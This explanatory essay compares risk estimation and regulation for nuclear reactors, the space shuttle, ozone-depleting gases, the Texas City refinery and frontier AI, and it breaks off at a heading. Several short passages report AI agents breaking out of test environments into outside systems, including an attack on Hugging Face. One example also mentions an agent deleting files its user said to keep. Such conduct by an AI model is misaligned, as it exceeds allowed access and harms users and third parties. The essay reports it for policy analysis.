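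The team combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and traces it back to the broken valves, failed pumps and human errors that could cause it. Engineers had records of how often valves and pumps failed, so the team could estimate the chance of an accident that had never happened by multiplying the probabilities along each path to a melted core and adding the results.

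Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years. Two backup pumps each fail to start one time in 100, and either can cool the core alone. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000, and the core melts this way once in 10 million reactor-years. Now suppose one pump failure in 20 comes from something that disables both pumps, such as a fire in shared cables. Both now fail about one time in 1,700, and this kind of meltdown becomes about six times as likely, although each pump is as reliable as before.

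Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and one happened while the team was finishing its work. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama who was checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the insulation around the cables. The fire disabled much of the emergency cooling, but the operators improvised and kept the core covered with water. It showed that the team's method could not easily quantify the risk from shared cables or the operators' ability to improvise.

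Before doing much of this analysis, Rasmussen had given the commissioners a rough estimate of one in a million for a serious meltdown. The draft of August 1974 put the chance of a core melt at about one in 17,000 per reactor-year, nearly 60 times higher, and the final version rounded this to one in 20,000. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and common causes, and little of it from the giant pipe break that designers had planned for. The AEC had commissioned the study partly as publicity, and its leaders did not expect some of the findings.

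The Executive Summary was much more reassuring. It said that accidents such as fires, explosions and plane crashes were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. It put the chance of 100 reactors causing an accident with 1,000 or more deaths at one in a million a year, the same as for a meteor striking an American population centre. Wellock traces this section to a commissioner, James Ramey, who wanted to compare nuclear power with everyday risks.

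The comparison set counts of actual plane crashes beside reactor figures that the team had calculated. The team claimed that its probabilities were right to within a factor of five either way. But American commercial reactors had run for only about 200 reactor-years without a core melting. Even if the true rate had been one meltdown per 500 reactor-years, the industry would have had a two-in-three chance of that record.

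### The Lewis review

The AEC's own regulatory staff were satisfied with the findings. In a covering letter to *Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, their director, L. Manning Muntzing, reported "substantial agreement" that the risk was very low. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) challenged the findings at length, and Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee on interior affairs, also wrote to the NRC with misgivings. The agency then appointed seven reviewers with a wide range of views on nuclear safety, under the physicist Harold Lewis.

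Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. They were certain that the team had understated its margin of error, but not by how much. The team had given operators no credit for improvising, which pushed the figure up, and had handled common-cause failures poorly, which pushed it down. The reviewers found the report so hard to follow that outsiders could not check it properly, and they thought its Executive Summary described the contents poorly. They still judged the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. One of the seven reviewers, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with much confidence that meltdowns were far rarer than experience had already established.

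Lewis and colleagues also complained that neither the NRC's researchers nor its rule-writers had given enough priority to small leaks, human errors and routine disturbances, which Rasmussen's team had usefully identified as important sources of danger.

On 18 January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), told Congress that the agency had withdrawn its endorsement of the Executive Summary and no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. Under the new policy, staff could still use the method to compare designs or rank accident paths, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision. *Nuclear Reactors*, from the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, noted the irony that the government was rethinking reactor safety just as the Carter administration was trying to speed up approvals for new plants.

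### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the water supply to its steam generators. A relief valve stuck open, and cooling water drained out through it. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The core partially melted, but the small release of radiation had no detectable effect on anyone's health, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. The accident brought much stricter regulation and led utilities to found INPO, the body that inspects their plants.

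People could cite the Three Mile Island accident as evidence for or against Rasmussen's numbers. *The ordeal at Three Mile Island* (Nuclear News, 1979) reports that he told a television audience the following Sunday that it was not a "major event" in the language of reactor safety studies. His team had indeed described a meltdown that killed nobody as the most likely kind. But engineers discovered in the 1980s that about half the core had melted, and American commercial reactors had run for only about 500 reactor-years by the time of the accident. The team's central estimate implied about a 2.5 per cent chance of a meltdown in that time, and the top of its claimed range implied about 12 per cent.

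The study's ranking of dangers held up much better than its estimate of the total risk. A routine disturbance, a small leak and a human error had combined to melt the core, and the team had singled out all three as dangers. Wellock credits the accident with restoring the study's reputation, and the NRC began to apply the study's findings afterwards.

The NRC had a disputed risk estimate and a list of weak points that its own reviewers accepted, and it was slow to act on the list. Similarly, people could argue for years about the odds that AI will cause human extinction while developers leave in place the weak test environments that almost everyone regards as a problem.

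### Shuttle engineers and their managers

Estimates of the space shuttle's risk also differed within NASA. On 28 January 1986 *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry's report, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the very low ones from management. He pointed out that on management's figure NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

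The 24 flights before the accident could not have shown whose estimate was right, because the chance of completing them without a loss was 79 per cent if the engineers were right and almost 100 per cent if the managers were. The loss of *Challenger* on the 25th flight was far more informative, because the chance of losing at least one shuttle in 25 flights was 22 per cent on the engineers' figure and 0.025 per cent on the managers', a ratio of nearly 900 to one. By the time NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, it had lost two in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

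NASA's managers had evidence that could have changed their minds earlier. Hot gas had repeatedly eroded the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets. According to Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report*, Feynman thought officials had fooled themselves by treating the seals' survival as a sign of strength. He compared them to people playing Russian roulette who take comfort from surviving the first shot.

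Disagreement about risk may not set AI apart from older industries, since experts also disagreed about the risks of nuclear reactors and space shuttles before the accidents. They agreed more closely afterward, partly because the accidents supplied data. Comparing AI today with nuclear power today therefore means comparing an ongoing dispute with one that accidents and decades of operation have narrowed.

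### Acting on the ozone layer

Governments have also acted on a danger while scientists were still arguing about its size. For a decade after Molina and Rowland warned about CFCs, scientists kept revising their estimates of how much ozone the gases would destroy, so officials had no settled figure to act on. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss at about 7 per cent. Its estimate rose to about 16 per cent in 1979, then fell to 5 to 9 per cent by 1982 and 2 to 4 per cent in 1984.

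In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The models had not predicted it, and researchers proposed rival explanations, such as unusual winds and solar activity. On 16 September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required richer countries to halve their consumption of CFCs by the end of the century. The negotiators had left the hole out of their calculations because nobody had explained it. American scientists were flying instruments into the hole that month, and two weeks after the signing they announced strong evidence that CFCs were causing it.

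Several things let countries agree on limits without agreeing on the science. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. Spray can manufacturers had already found other propellants, and American producers, who expected controls at home, preferred a treaty that also bound their European competitors. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. CFCs last for decades in the atmosphere, so the damage from waiting would have been hard to undo. An official American analysis put the benefits to the United States at more than 100 times the costs, which left plenty of room for error in the ozone estimates.

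The treaty was also easy to revise. It required governments to reassess the science at least every four years and let them change the limits. In 1990 they agreed to phase out the main CFCs completely. If the danger had proved smaller than scientists feared, governments could have relaxed the controls.

News of the ozone hole probably frightened politicians, even if the negotiators left it out of their calculations, and this makes the treaty a weaker example of action under dispute. The American ban on CFC aerosols is a better example because it came before anyone had reported the hole.

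AI shares some of these conditions. Few companies build frontier models, and a released model can be as hard to recall as a released gas. But there is no cheap substitute for frontier AI, as there was for the propellant, and pausing its development could mean losing enormous benefits. The precedent therefore supports inexpensive measures, such as incident reports and secure test environments, more than it supports halting the technology.

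### What AI experts estimate

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. One version of its question asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5 per cent. Another asked for the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and the median was 10 per cent. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two versions, but a doubling suggests that many respondents did not have a firm number in mind. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers contacted took part, and knowing how to build a model does not make someone good at forecasting its effects.

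In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on particular dangers, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term questions. Participants debated in teams for months and earned money for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The AI experts still gave a median chance of 3 per cent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38 per cent from the superforecasters.

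The institute then asked 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to spend eight weeks working out why they disagreed. The two groups' median estimates hardly changed.

| Who answered | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment because of AI | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023, other wording | The same, because people cannot control AI | 10% |
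| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Worried group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 0.12% |

The worried group and the sceptics disagreed much less about the longer term. For a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the worried group's median estimate was 40 per cent and the sceptics' was 30 per cent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon powerful AI would arrive and how quickly the world would change.

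Some of the shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached it in July 2025. Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. That is a reason to lean towards the experts, but only slightly, because the institute found no clear link between accuracy on short-term questions and views about extinction. Participants in all three exercises gave their answers before AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026.

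### Figures from the people who build it

Some of the highest estimates come from people building the technology. According to AP, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in 2025 that AI's future had a 1 in 4 chance of going "really, really badly". The phrase covers more than extinction, so his figure is not directly comparable with the survey medians. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has put the risk of catastrophe below 0.01 per cent.

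Developers have reasons to exaggerate the danger. Saying that a product could end civilisation makes it sound powerful, and strict rules may hurt small competitors more than large ones. When a company sells shares, its lawyers also want the prospectus to mention every danger, because investors who have been warned find it harder to sue. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares in the autumn of 2026, and its draft prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to an opinion article published by Common Dreams that cites Reuters.

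Developers also have reasons to play the danger down. Public alarm invites laws that could stop them selling their models. According to the same article, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, about 80 per cent of it under contracts it cannot cancel, so a pause would be ruinously expensive. Amodei wrote about AI accidents in 2016, five years before he co-founded the company, so he did not invent the worry to sell Claude. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, has put the risk at 10 to 20 per cent. Meta, LeCun's former employer, had its own interest in a low figure because it released its models openly and stood to lose from rules against doing so.

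On balance it is reasonable to discount the developers' numbers without dismissing them. Outsiders would learn more from the technical staff. NASA's engineers estimated the risk much more accurately than their managers did, and lower-level staff at TEPCO were more worried about tsunamis than their superiors were. A regulator would learn more from an anonymous survey inside each AI company, with precise questions about particular failures, than from another interview with a chief executive.

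### Whether to use the numbers at all

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in July 2024 that estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. In their newsletter, *AI Snake Oil*, they considered three ways to justify a probability. One is to count similar events, as insurers do with car crashes, but there are no past extinctions from AI to count. Another is to calculate from a well-tested theory, as astronomers can for an asteroid's path, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgment, which they consider a feeling expressed as a number.

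Narayanan and Kapoor add that nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at estimating tiny probabilities. A person who says 1 per cent for many events that really have a chance of 1 in 10,000 will lose hardly any points, because almost none of the events happen. Good scores on elections and wars are therefore weak evidence of this skill. They also argue that the state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

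Tokson (2024), a law professor, replies in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that this principle would rule out many existing laws, since governments already regulate climate change, pandemics and genetic modification on the basis of rough estimates. He concedes that the uncertainty about AI is greater and that regulation might still be unwise if its likely costs outweighed its benefits, but argues that uncertainty alone is not enough reason to reject it. When a new technology carries a more than trivial risk of catastrophe, he recommends the "maximin" rule, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad.

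Maximin may not help decide whether to regulate AI strictly. Strict regulation in one country might leave a more reckless country to build the most powerful AI, so the worst outcome would be the same with or without it. Applying the rule only to "nontrivial" risks also requires somebody to judge that the risk is not trivial, and that judgment depends on the disputed probability.

Tokson also rejects the claim that AI extinction has no useful precedents. He would split it into three steps: building an AI more capable than people, failing to align its goals with theirs, and the extinction of a species displaced by something stronger. Past cases, from chess programs to invasive animals, provide evidence on each step, and one can multiply the resulting estimates. This is Rasmussen's method with much worse data. If, for example, the steps have estimated chances of 30, 20 and 10 per cent, their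 product is 0.6 per cent. If each estimate is three times too low, the true figure is about 16 per cent, and if each is three times too high, it is about 0.02 per cent. That range is almost as wide as the gap between the worried and sceptical groups.

He also overstates expert concern when he writes that, in a recent survey, a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 per cent or more. In the AI Impacts survey, the share was between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording, and only one version of the question produced a majority.

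The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would be worth having whether the risk is large or negligible. The NRC took a similar middle course in 1979, when it stopped relying on Rasmussen's estimate of total risk but kept using his figures to compare designs and rank dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a forecast of extinction is too weak to justify a ban by itself. But an official who does nothing because the forecast is weak is also relying on an estimate that the risk is small enough to ignore.

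### Two experts and one decision

An official may have to decide using only the disputed figures. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent and another at 0.01 per cent. The arithmetic mean of these estimates is about 5 per cent, and the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 0.3 per cent. Suppose also that a proposed safety measure would cut the risk by a tenth, whatever the risk is. With the arithmetic mean as the estimate, the measure lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points, so it is worth its cost if the loss from a catastrophe would be more than 200 times that cost. The table shows the same calculation for the other figures and for a measure that costs $10 billion.

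| Figure the official uses | Chance of catastrophe | Loss must exceed cost by | Loss at which $10 billion pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried expert | 10% | 100-fold | $1 trillion |
| Arithmetic mean | 5% | 200-fold | $2 trillion |
| Geometric mean | 0.3% | 3,200-fold | $32 trillion |
| Sceptical expert | 0.01% | 100,000-fold | $1,000 trillion |

The International Monetary Fund estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic would cost the world about $14 trillion in lost output by the end of 2024. For a catastrophe of that size, the measure is well worth its cost if the risk estimates are combined using the arithmetic mean, but not if they are combined using the geometric mean. The choice of mean matters much less if the catastrophe is human extinction. Even on the sceptic's estimate, the measure is worth its cost if the loss exceeds $1,000 trillion, which is only about $120,000 for each person alive.

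The arithmetic mean is appropriate when an official thinks that one expert has the right picture of the world but can't tell which. The average is then the chance of catastrophe, given what the official knows. The geometric mean is appropriate when both experts share the same picture of the world but each misjudges the risk by some multiple. It has tended to do well on ordinary forecasting questions, where people share most of their information. The two AI experts seem to have different pictures, so the arithmetic mean is the better choice for this decision.

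The old dispute over reactor shutdowns is another reason to be careful with the geometric mean. The geometric mean of General Electric's estimate of one in 400 trillion and the staff's estimate of one in 1,000 is about one in 650 million, far below anything independent experts believed. The arithmetic mean is one in 2,000, well inside their range. A single estimate of exactly zero would also make the geometric mean zero, however many other experts disagreed.

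The arithmetic mean has the opposite weakness, since one alarmist can push it up. An official can respond by weighting the experts unequally. If the sceptic seems nine times as likely to be right, the pooled figure falls to about 1 per cent, which is still 100 times the sceptic's estimate. To reach 0.02 per cent, the official would have to be about 99.9 per cent sure that the worried expert was wrong.

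The example also shows when it makes sense to do more research before acting. With a $14 trillion loss and equal weight on the two experts, the measure saves $140 billion on average if the worried expert is right and $140 million if the sceptic is right. Acting at once is therefore worth about $60 billion after subtracting the $10 billion cost. If a perfect study could show who was right, the official would spend the $10 billion only if it was needed. The expected gain would rise to $65 billion, so the study would be worth up to about $5 billion if it caused no delay. But if the danger is spread evenly over 20 years and the official waits two years for the study, the measure prevents only nine-tenths as much harm, and the expected gain falls to $58 billion. The official would then do slightly better to act first and commission the study anyway.

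The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the measure cuts the risk by a tenth. For many AI safety measures, that figure is as uncertain as the risk itself. The calculation also leaves out the benefits that a measure might delay, which officials would have to count as part of its cost.

### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Insurers have some practice at pricing events without precedent. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the government shares the largest terrorism losses with private insurers. Since 2016 the US Treasury has run an annual "data call", in which officials describe an imaginary attack in detail and ask insurers what they would have to pay. One scenario was a car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium across Atlanta. According to *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter,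 Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026), the 2026 scenario begins with terrorists exploding a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider.

All but the smallest insurers must answer, and at least 90 per cent of them do. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, losses exceeded $240 billion. The programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues want a similar exercise for AI. They argue that terrorism looked uninsurable in the autumn of 2001 and that a healthy market now exists. They also expect underwriters to calm some fears, because people who estimate losses for a living are likely to discount far-fetched stories.

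The data call mainly asks how much an attack would cost, not how likely it is, which is the more disputed question for AI. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter and colleagues propose asking for both. A team would write a detailed story of a catastrophe, such as a terrorist who uses an AI model to design a nerve agent, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and spreads it through the New York subway. Underwriters who had no part in writing the story would estimate its probability and cost. The agency in charge would combine and publish the estimates, then start again with a new story. Each round would identify some dangers that had not been imagined before. The details would also suggest remedies. For example, a story involving a school laboratory draws attention to who can use one.

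Loss estimates can help even if nobody agrees on the probabilities. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million and cuts the chance of the $240 billion attack by a tenth. It pays for itself if that chance would otherwise be above roughly 0.4 per cent over the years the safeguard lasts. Officials then need only judge whether the chance is above or below 0.4 per cent, and people who disagree about the exact figure may still agree about that.

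Insurers' figures for AI would probably be less reliable than their figures for terrorism. They sell terrorism cover and lose money if they misjudge the risk, but several have been trying to exclude AI claims from their policies. They also have very little data on AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and recommends a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on aviation's confidential reporting system, to supply the data. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an AI catastrophe could be global and trigger other catastrophes, which would make it much harder to price than one bomb in one city.

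The government could also set the price itself. Trout (2024) proposed a compulsory scheme in which developers of the largest models would pay the government for cover against AI disasters. Charges would reflect each developer's risk, so better precautions would lower them. But Trout accepts that the financial case for the scheme, which rests on what disasters would cost governments, does not extend to existential risks, because a government could not pay for those either.

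## Patterns of neglect that hold despite the differences

The Treasury's terrorism exercise is unusual because it makes officials and insurers think through disasters that have not happened. More often, organisations have neglected rare disasters, and the same habits recur. They counted frequent small harms and overlooked large ones, discounted warnings, let the wish to promote an industry weaken its safety, waited for a disaster before writing binding rules, and lost interest afterwards. Each habit will carry over to frontier AI if it can take hold when a danger is new and changes quickly, its size is disputed, it has no established regulator, and a few companies understand it best.

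### Counting injuries at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit after maintenance. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. Sixteen minutes before the explosion the tower held 158 feet of liquid, but an instrument showed about 8 feet, and a separate alarm never sounded. The liquid overflowed and shot out of a tall stack. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour, and the explosion killed 15 contractors in and around temporary office trailers and injured 180 other people. BP had placed some of the trailers within 121 feet of the drum at the foot of the stack.

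The refinery had a very low rate of personal injuries, such as those from falls and vehicle accidents. The Board concluded that this low rate had misled BP about process safety, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions. BP had based its incentive schemes and plant goals entirely on measures of personal safety. After the accident, it appointed an outside panel, led by former secretary of state James Baker, to examine its five American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that the company had "mistakenly interpreted" improving injury rates as a sign of acceptable process safety.

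The mistake grew out of a 1931 estimate by H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Many safety managers came to believe that preventing small accidents would prevent large ones. That works when both have the same causes, but a campaign against trips and falls does not fix a faulty gauge on a tower. Managers could not have seen the danger in the yearly figures either. Twenty-three people had died at the refinery in the previous 30 years, and at that rate it would have taken almost 20 years for as many to die as the explosion killed.

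The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, relied on similar numbers and concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates. It made only one planned process-safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. After the explosion, OSHA found 301 wilful violations at the refinery, most of which must have been long-standing. BP paid a $21 million fine, then the largest in the agency's history.

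The Board pointed to guidelines that have companies also track near misses and "leading indicators", such as the share of equipment inspections finished on time. These show whether the precautions against a rare disaster are working, even in a year without one.

This kind of neglect requires only frequent harms that are easy to count and a rare harm with different causes. Frontier AI has both, and a developer could repeat BP's mistake today. A falling rate of offensive chatbot replies is weak evidence about whether the same company's agents would break out of a test environment. There is no AI regulator to aim inspections at the wrong harms, but companies and legislators can still judge safety by whatever is easy to count.

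### Everyday AI harms and catastrophic ones

People who work on bias, fraud and privacy and people who worry about AI catastrophes sometimes accuse each other of taking up scarce attention. OSHA's record supports the second group's complaint, since the Chemical Safety Board found that the agency's focus on high-injury sites had reduced its attention to catastrophic accidents. American AI policy provides weaker evidence. According to AP, the legislative framework that the White House issued in March 2026 called on Congress to protect children, prevent surging electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach people to use AI. AP's summary mentions no catastrophic risks, but the framework came four months before the attack on Hugging Face.

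In the EU, by contrast, a law aimed at ordinary harms came to cover very large ones too. The AI Act began as a law about particular uses of AI, such as hiring and credit, so legislators could add the chapter on general-purpose models to a bill that already had committees, staff and penalties.

Research on public opinion also gives little support to the idea that one concern must displace the other. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but they remained more concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments tested whether large dangers crowd out small ones, which is the opposite of what happened at OSHA. Public concern is also easier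 to divide between dangers than an inspector's time.

Work on everyday harms probably helps prevent catastrophes most when the two share causes or call for the same legal powers. An agent that deletes files its user told it to keep has gone wrong in much the same way as one that attacks another company, so a regulator can learn from counting the small failures. Bias in lending software has different causes, but investigating it could still give an agency practice in demanding a company's records.

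Such access matters for both kinds of harm. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait of Britain's AI Security Institute discussed harm to children at a June conference. He said that it took whistleblowers and internal studies to get enough evidence to act on social media, and that private conversations with chatbots posed an even harder problem.

Other work is likely to displace work on rare disasters when an agency's leaders set one target for all its cases, as in the hypothetical dam inspectorate. A separate budget for rare disasters would guard against this.

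### Warnings that managers discount

BP had received unusually specific warnings about Texas City. The Chemical Safety Board's report lists a 2002 study that warned of a major accident at the site, a 2003 audit that called the condition of its equipment poor, and three major accidents in 2004. The key risks recorded for 2005 included "Texas City kills someone". Consultants who assessed the refinery shortly before the explosion reported that most people there saw the unsafe conditions as proof that production and cost-cutting mattered more than protection. BP's executives nonetheless told the refinery to cut capital spending by another 25 per cent in 2005.

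In hindsight these warnings look more decisive than they were, since similar warnings existed at places that had no disaster. The Baker panel found significant problems with process-safety culture at all five of BP's American refineries, only one of which had exploded.

Suppose 20 refineries out of 100 have alarming audits. Each of these has a 1-in-200 chance of a disaster each year, and each of the others has a 1-in-2,000 chance. About 70 per cent of disasters will then happen at refineries with alarming audits, so inquiries will usually find that there was a warning. Yet a manager who ignores such an audit has a 99.5 per cent chance of no disaster that year. Texas City had nine plant managers in about ten years, so most left long before they could expect to learn that a warning was right. Managers who discounted warnings therefore rarely saw a disaster follow, even though the warnings were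 informative and acting on them could have been well worth the cost.

Frontier AI makes warnings easier to discount. People who warn of a new hazard have no past accident to point to, and when experts dispute the size of a risk, anyone who wants to dismiss a warning can cite one who disagrees with it. It will also be right to discount some warnings, since nobody can act on every prediction about an unfamiliar technology.

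Governments did not ignore the warnings about AI and hacking in 2026. At the June conference, Strait said that in some cases AI models needed "very little human input" to carry out attacks. Bracy reports that President Trump had signed an executive order on cyber risks from frontier AI only days earlier. But an attack by a developer's own agents during a test was a narrower danger, which people at the companies were best placed to foresee. Anthropic's misconfigured tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency, but the public did not learn of the resulting break-ins until the end of July. Anthropic may not have known of them much earlier, but whether or not it did, outsiders had no warning to discount.

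### Promotion and safety

Officials can count an industry's revenue but not the accidents their rules prevent. The usual example of how this weakens regulation is the Minerals Management Service, which both collected revenue from offshore drilling and regulated its safety. However, the agency's Pacific office inspected often under the same dual mandate.

The US Navy is a better counterexample. A single office both develops the reactors for its ships and regulates their safety, and the Navy says it has never had a reactor accident. The Baker panel's report calls the record exemplary and counts 128 million miles of travel by nuclear warships since 1953. One panel member had run the programme, so the panel's verdict is not neutral, but few people dispute that the record is very good. The office has no shareholders, and its director normally serves for eight years and is answerable for accidents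 as well as performance. Combining the two roles seems most dangerous when officials get credit for growth but can expect to leave before an accident happens.

For AI, the best evidence so far concerns chips. Lau and colleagues report that the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Commerce agents had also spent months investigating a large Nvidia customer, Megaspeed, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure, and a referral to prosecutors can be a sign of seriousness. But Commerce did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist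 until 23 November, after weeks of press coverage. Export licensing differs from checking whether a model is safe, so the episode shows only that the same pressures exist in this industry.

Politicians can promote an industry directly, so this pattern can occur without an agency that has a dual mandate. Trump regards AI as critical to global competition and has encouraged companies to police themselves. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that Governor Greg Abbott said Texas would become the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026, as voters turned against data centres, he announced that the state would stop issuing permits for them, and he still lost his bid for re-election. Public anger can therefore reverse promotion quickly. But Texas voters were angry mainly about the buildings, and a governor can restrict those without assessing what the models inside them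 can do.

### What voters reward

Congress often writes safety rules after disasters. OSHA's process-safety rule resulted from catastrophic accidents at chemical plants and refineries, including a toxic release in 1984. Congress ordered the rule in 1990, and it took effect in 1992. Exceptions include the American ban on CFC aerosols. Rules that prevent a first disaster attract less notice than rules that follow one, which makes the pattern look more common than it is.

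Voters may be part of the reason governments neglect disaster preparedness. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) examined county results in US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, along with disaster damage and federal spending on relief and preparedness. It compared each county with itself across elections, so that lasting differences between counties would not distort the results, and controlled for disaster damage. The president's party gained votes where the government spent more on relief, but spending on preparedness brought no detectable gain.

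Federal spending was consistent with these incentives, averaging about $3 billion a year for relief and about $200 million for preparedness from 1985 to 2004. Healy and Malhotra also used the damage counties suffered after receiving preparedness money to estimate that each dollar prevented about $15 in future damage.

That estimate is uncertain, because a few very large storms account for much of the damage in any period, and places that win preparedness grants may already be better organised. The National Institute of Building Sciences, an American non-profit, estimated in 2019 that federal mitigation grants saved about $6 for every dollar spent. Even at that lower figure, voters were not rewarding politicians for an excellent investment.

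John Gasper and Andrew Reeves (2011) found that voters punished presidents who refused a governor's request for disaster aid, so the study above does not show that voters are indifferent to disasters. Voters notice whether help arrives, but they can't easily notice a flood that a levee prevented. The benefits of an AI safety rule are just as hard to notice, and perhaps harder, since most voters know what a levee is for. Voters' failure to reward prevention matters only where there are elections, so this pattern applies less directly to appointed officials such as European commissioners. It doesn't depend on any of the five differences.

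### From the July attack to December

The Hugging Face attack is a partial test of whether rules follow disasters. Some government action came before it, including the June executive order and the FRONTIER Act, which Crowell & Moring dates to June. The table lists the main steps taken after the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What governments and legislators did | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| July | House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act; Senator Mark Warner proposed federal testing of models | None unless Congress acts |
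| 2 August | The European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models | Binding, under a 2024 law |
| 24 August | The EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information | Binding, under the same law |
| September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | None unless Congress passes it |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies signed the White House accord | Voluntary |
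| 30 September | An FTC official confirmed an inquiry into AI companies | Existing powers to demand records |
| November | House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus; Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act | None unless Congress passes the bill |
| November | The European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents | Existing powers, of uncertain reach |

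The steps with legal force all relied on laws passed before the attack, and Axios reported that the FTC inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. By 4 December, 20 weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, Congress had passed no new law on frontier AI safety.

Twenty weeks is too soon to conclude that the attack will not lead to a law. Congress took less than three months to act after the *Moselle* explosion in 1838, but it took 17 months after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989. The attack has also influenced proposals. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's version of the FRONTIER Act would expand the reporting of safety incidents and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

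The attack was a near miss that killed nobody, and strict laws usually follow disasters. But size may not be decisive. Simon MacDougall, who introduced the panel at the June conference, said it was "not always the biggest event" that brought new regulation, since timing, public pressure and media reaction also mattered. The attack came during a 2026 election campaign in which AI was already unpopular.

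### What pollsters asked in November

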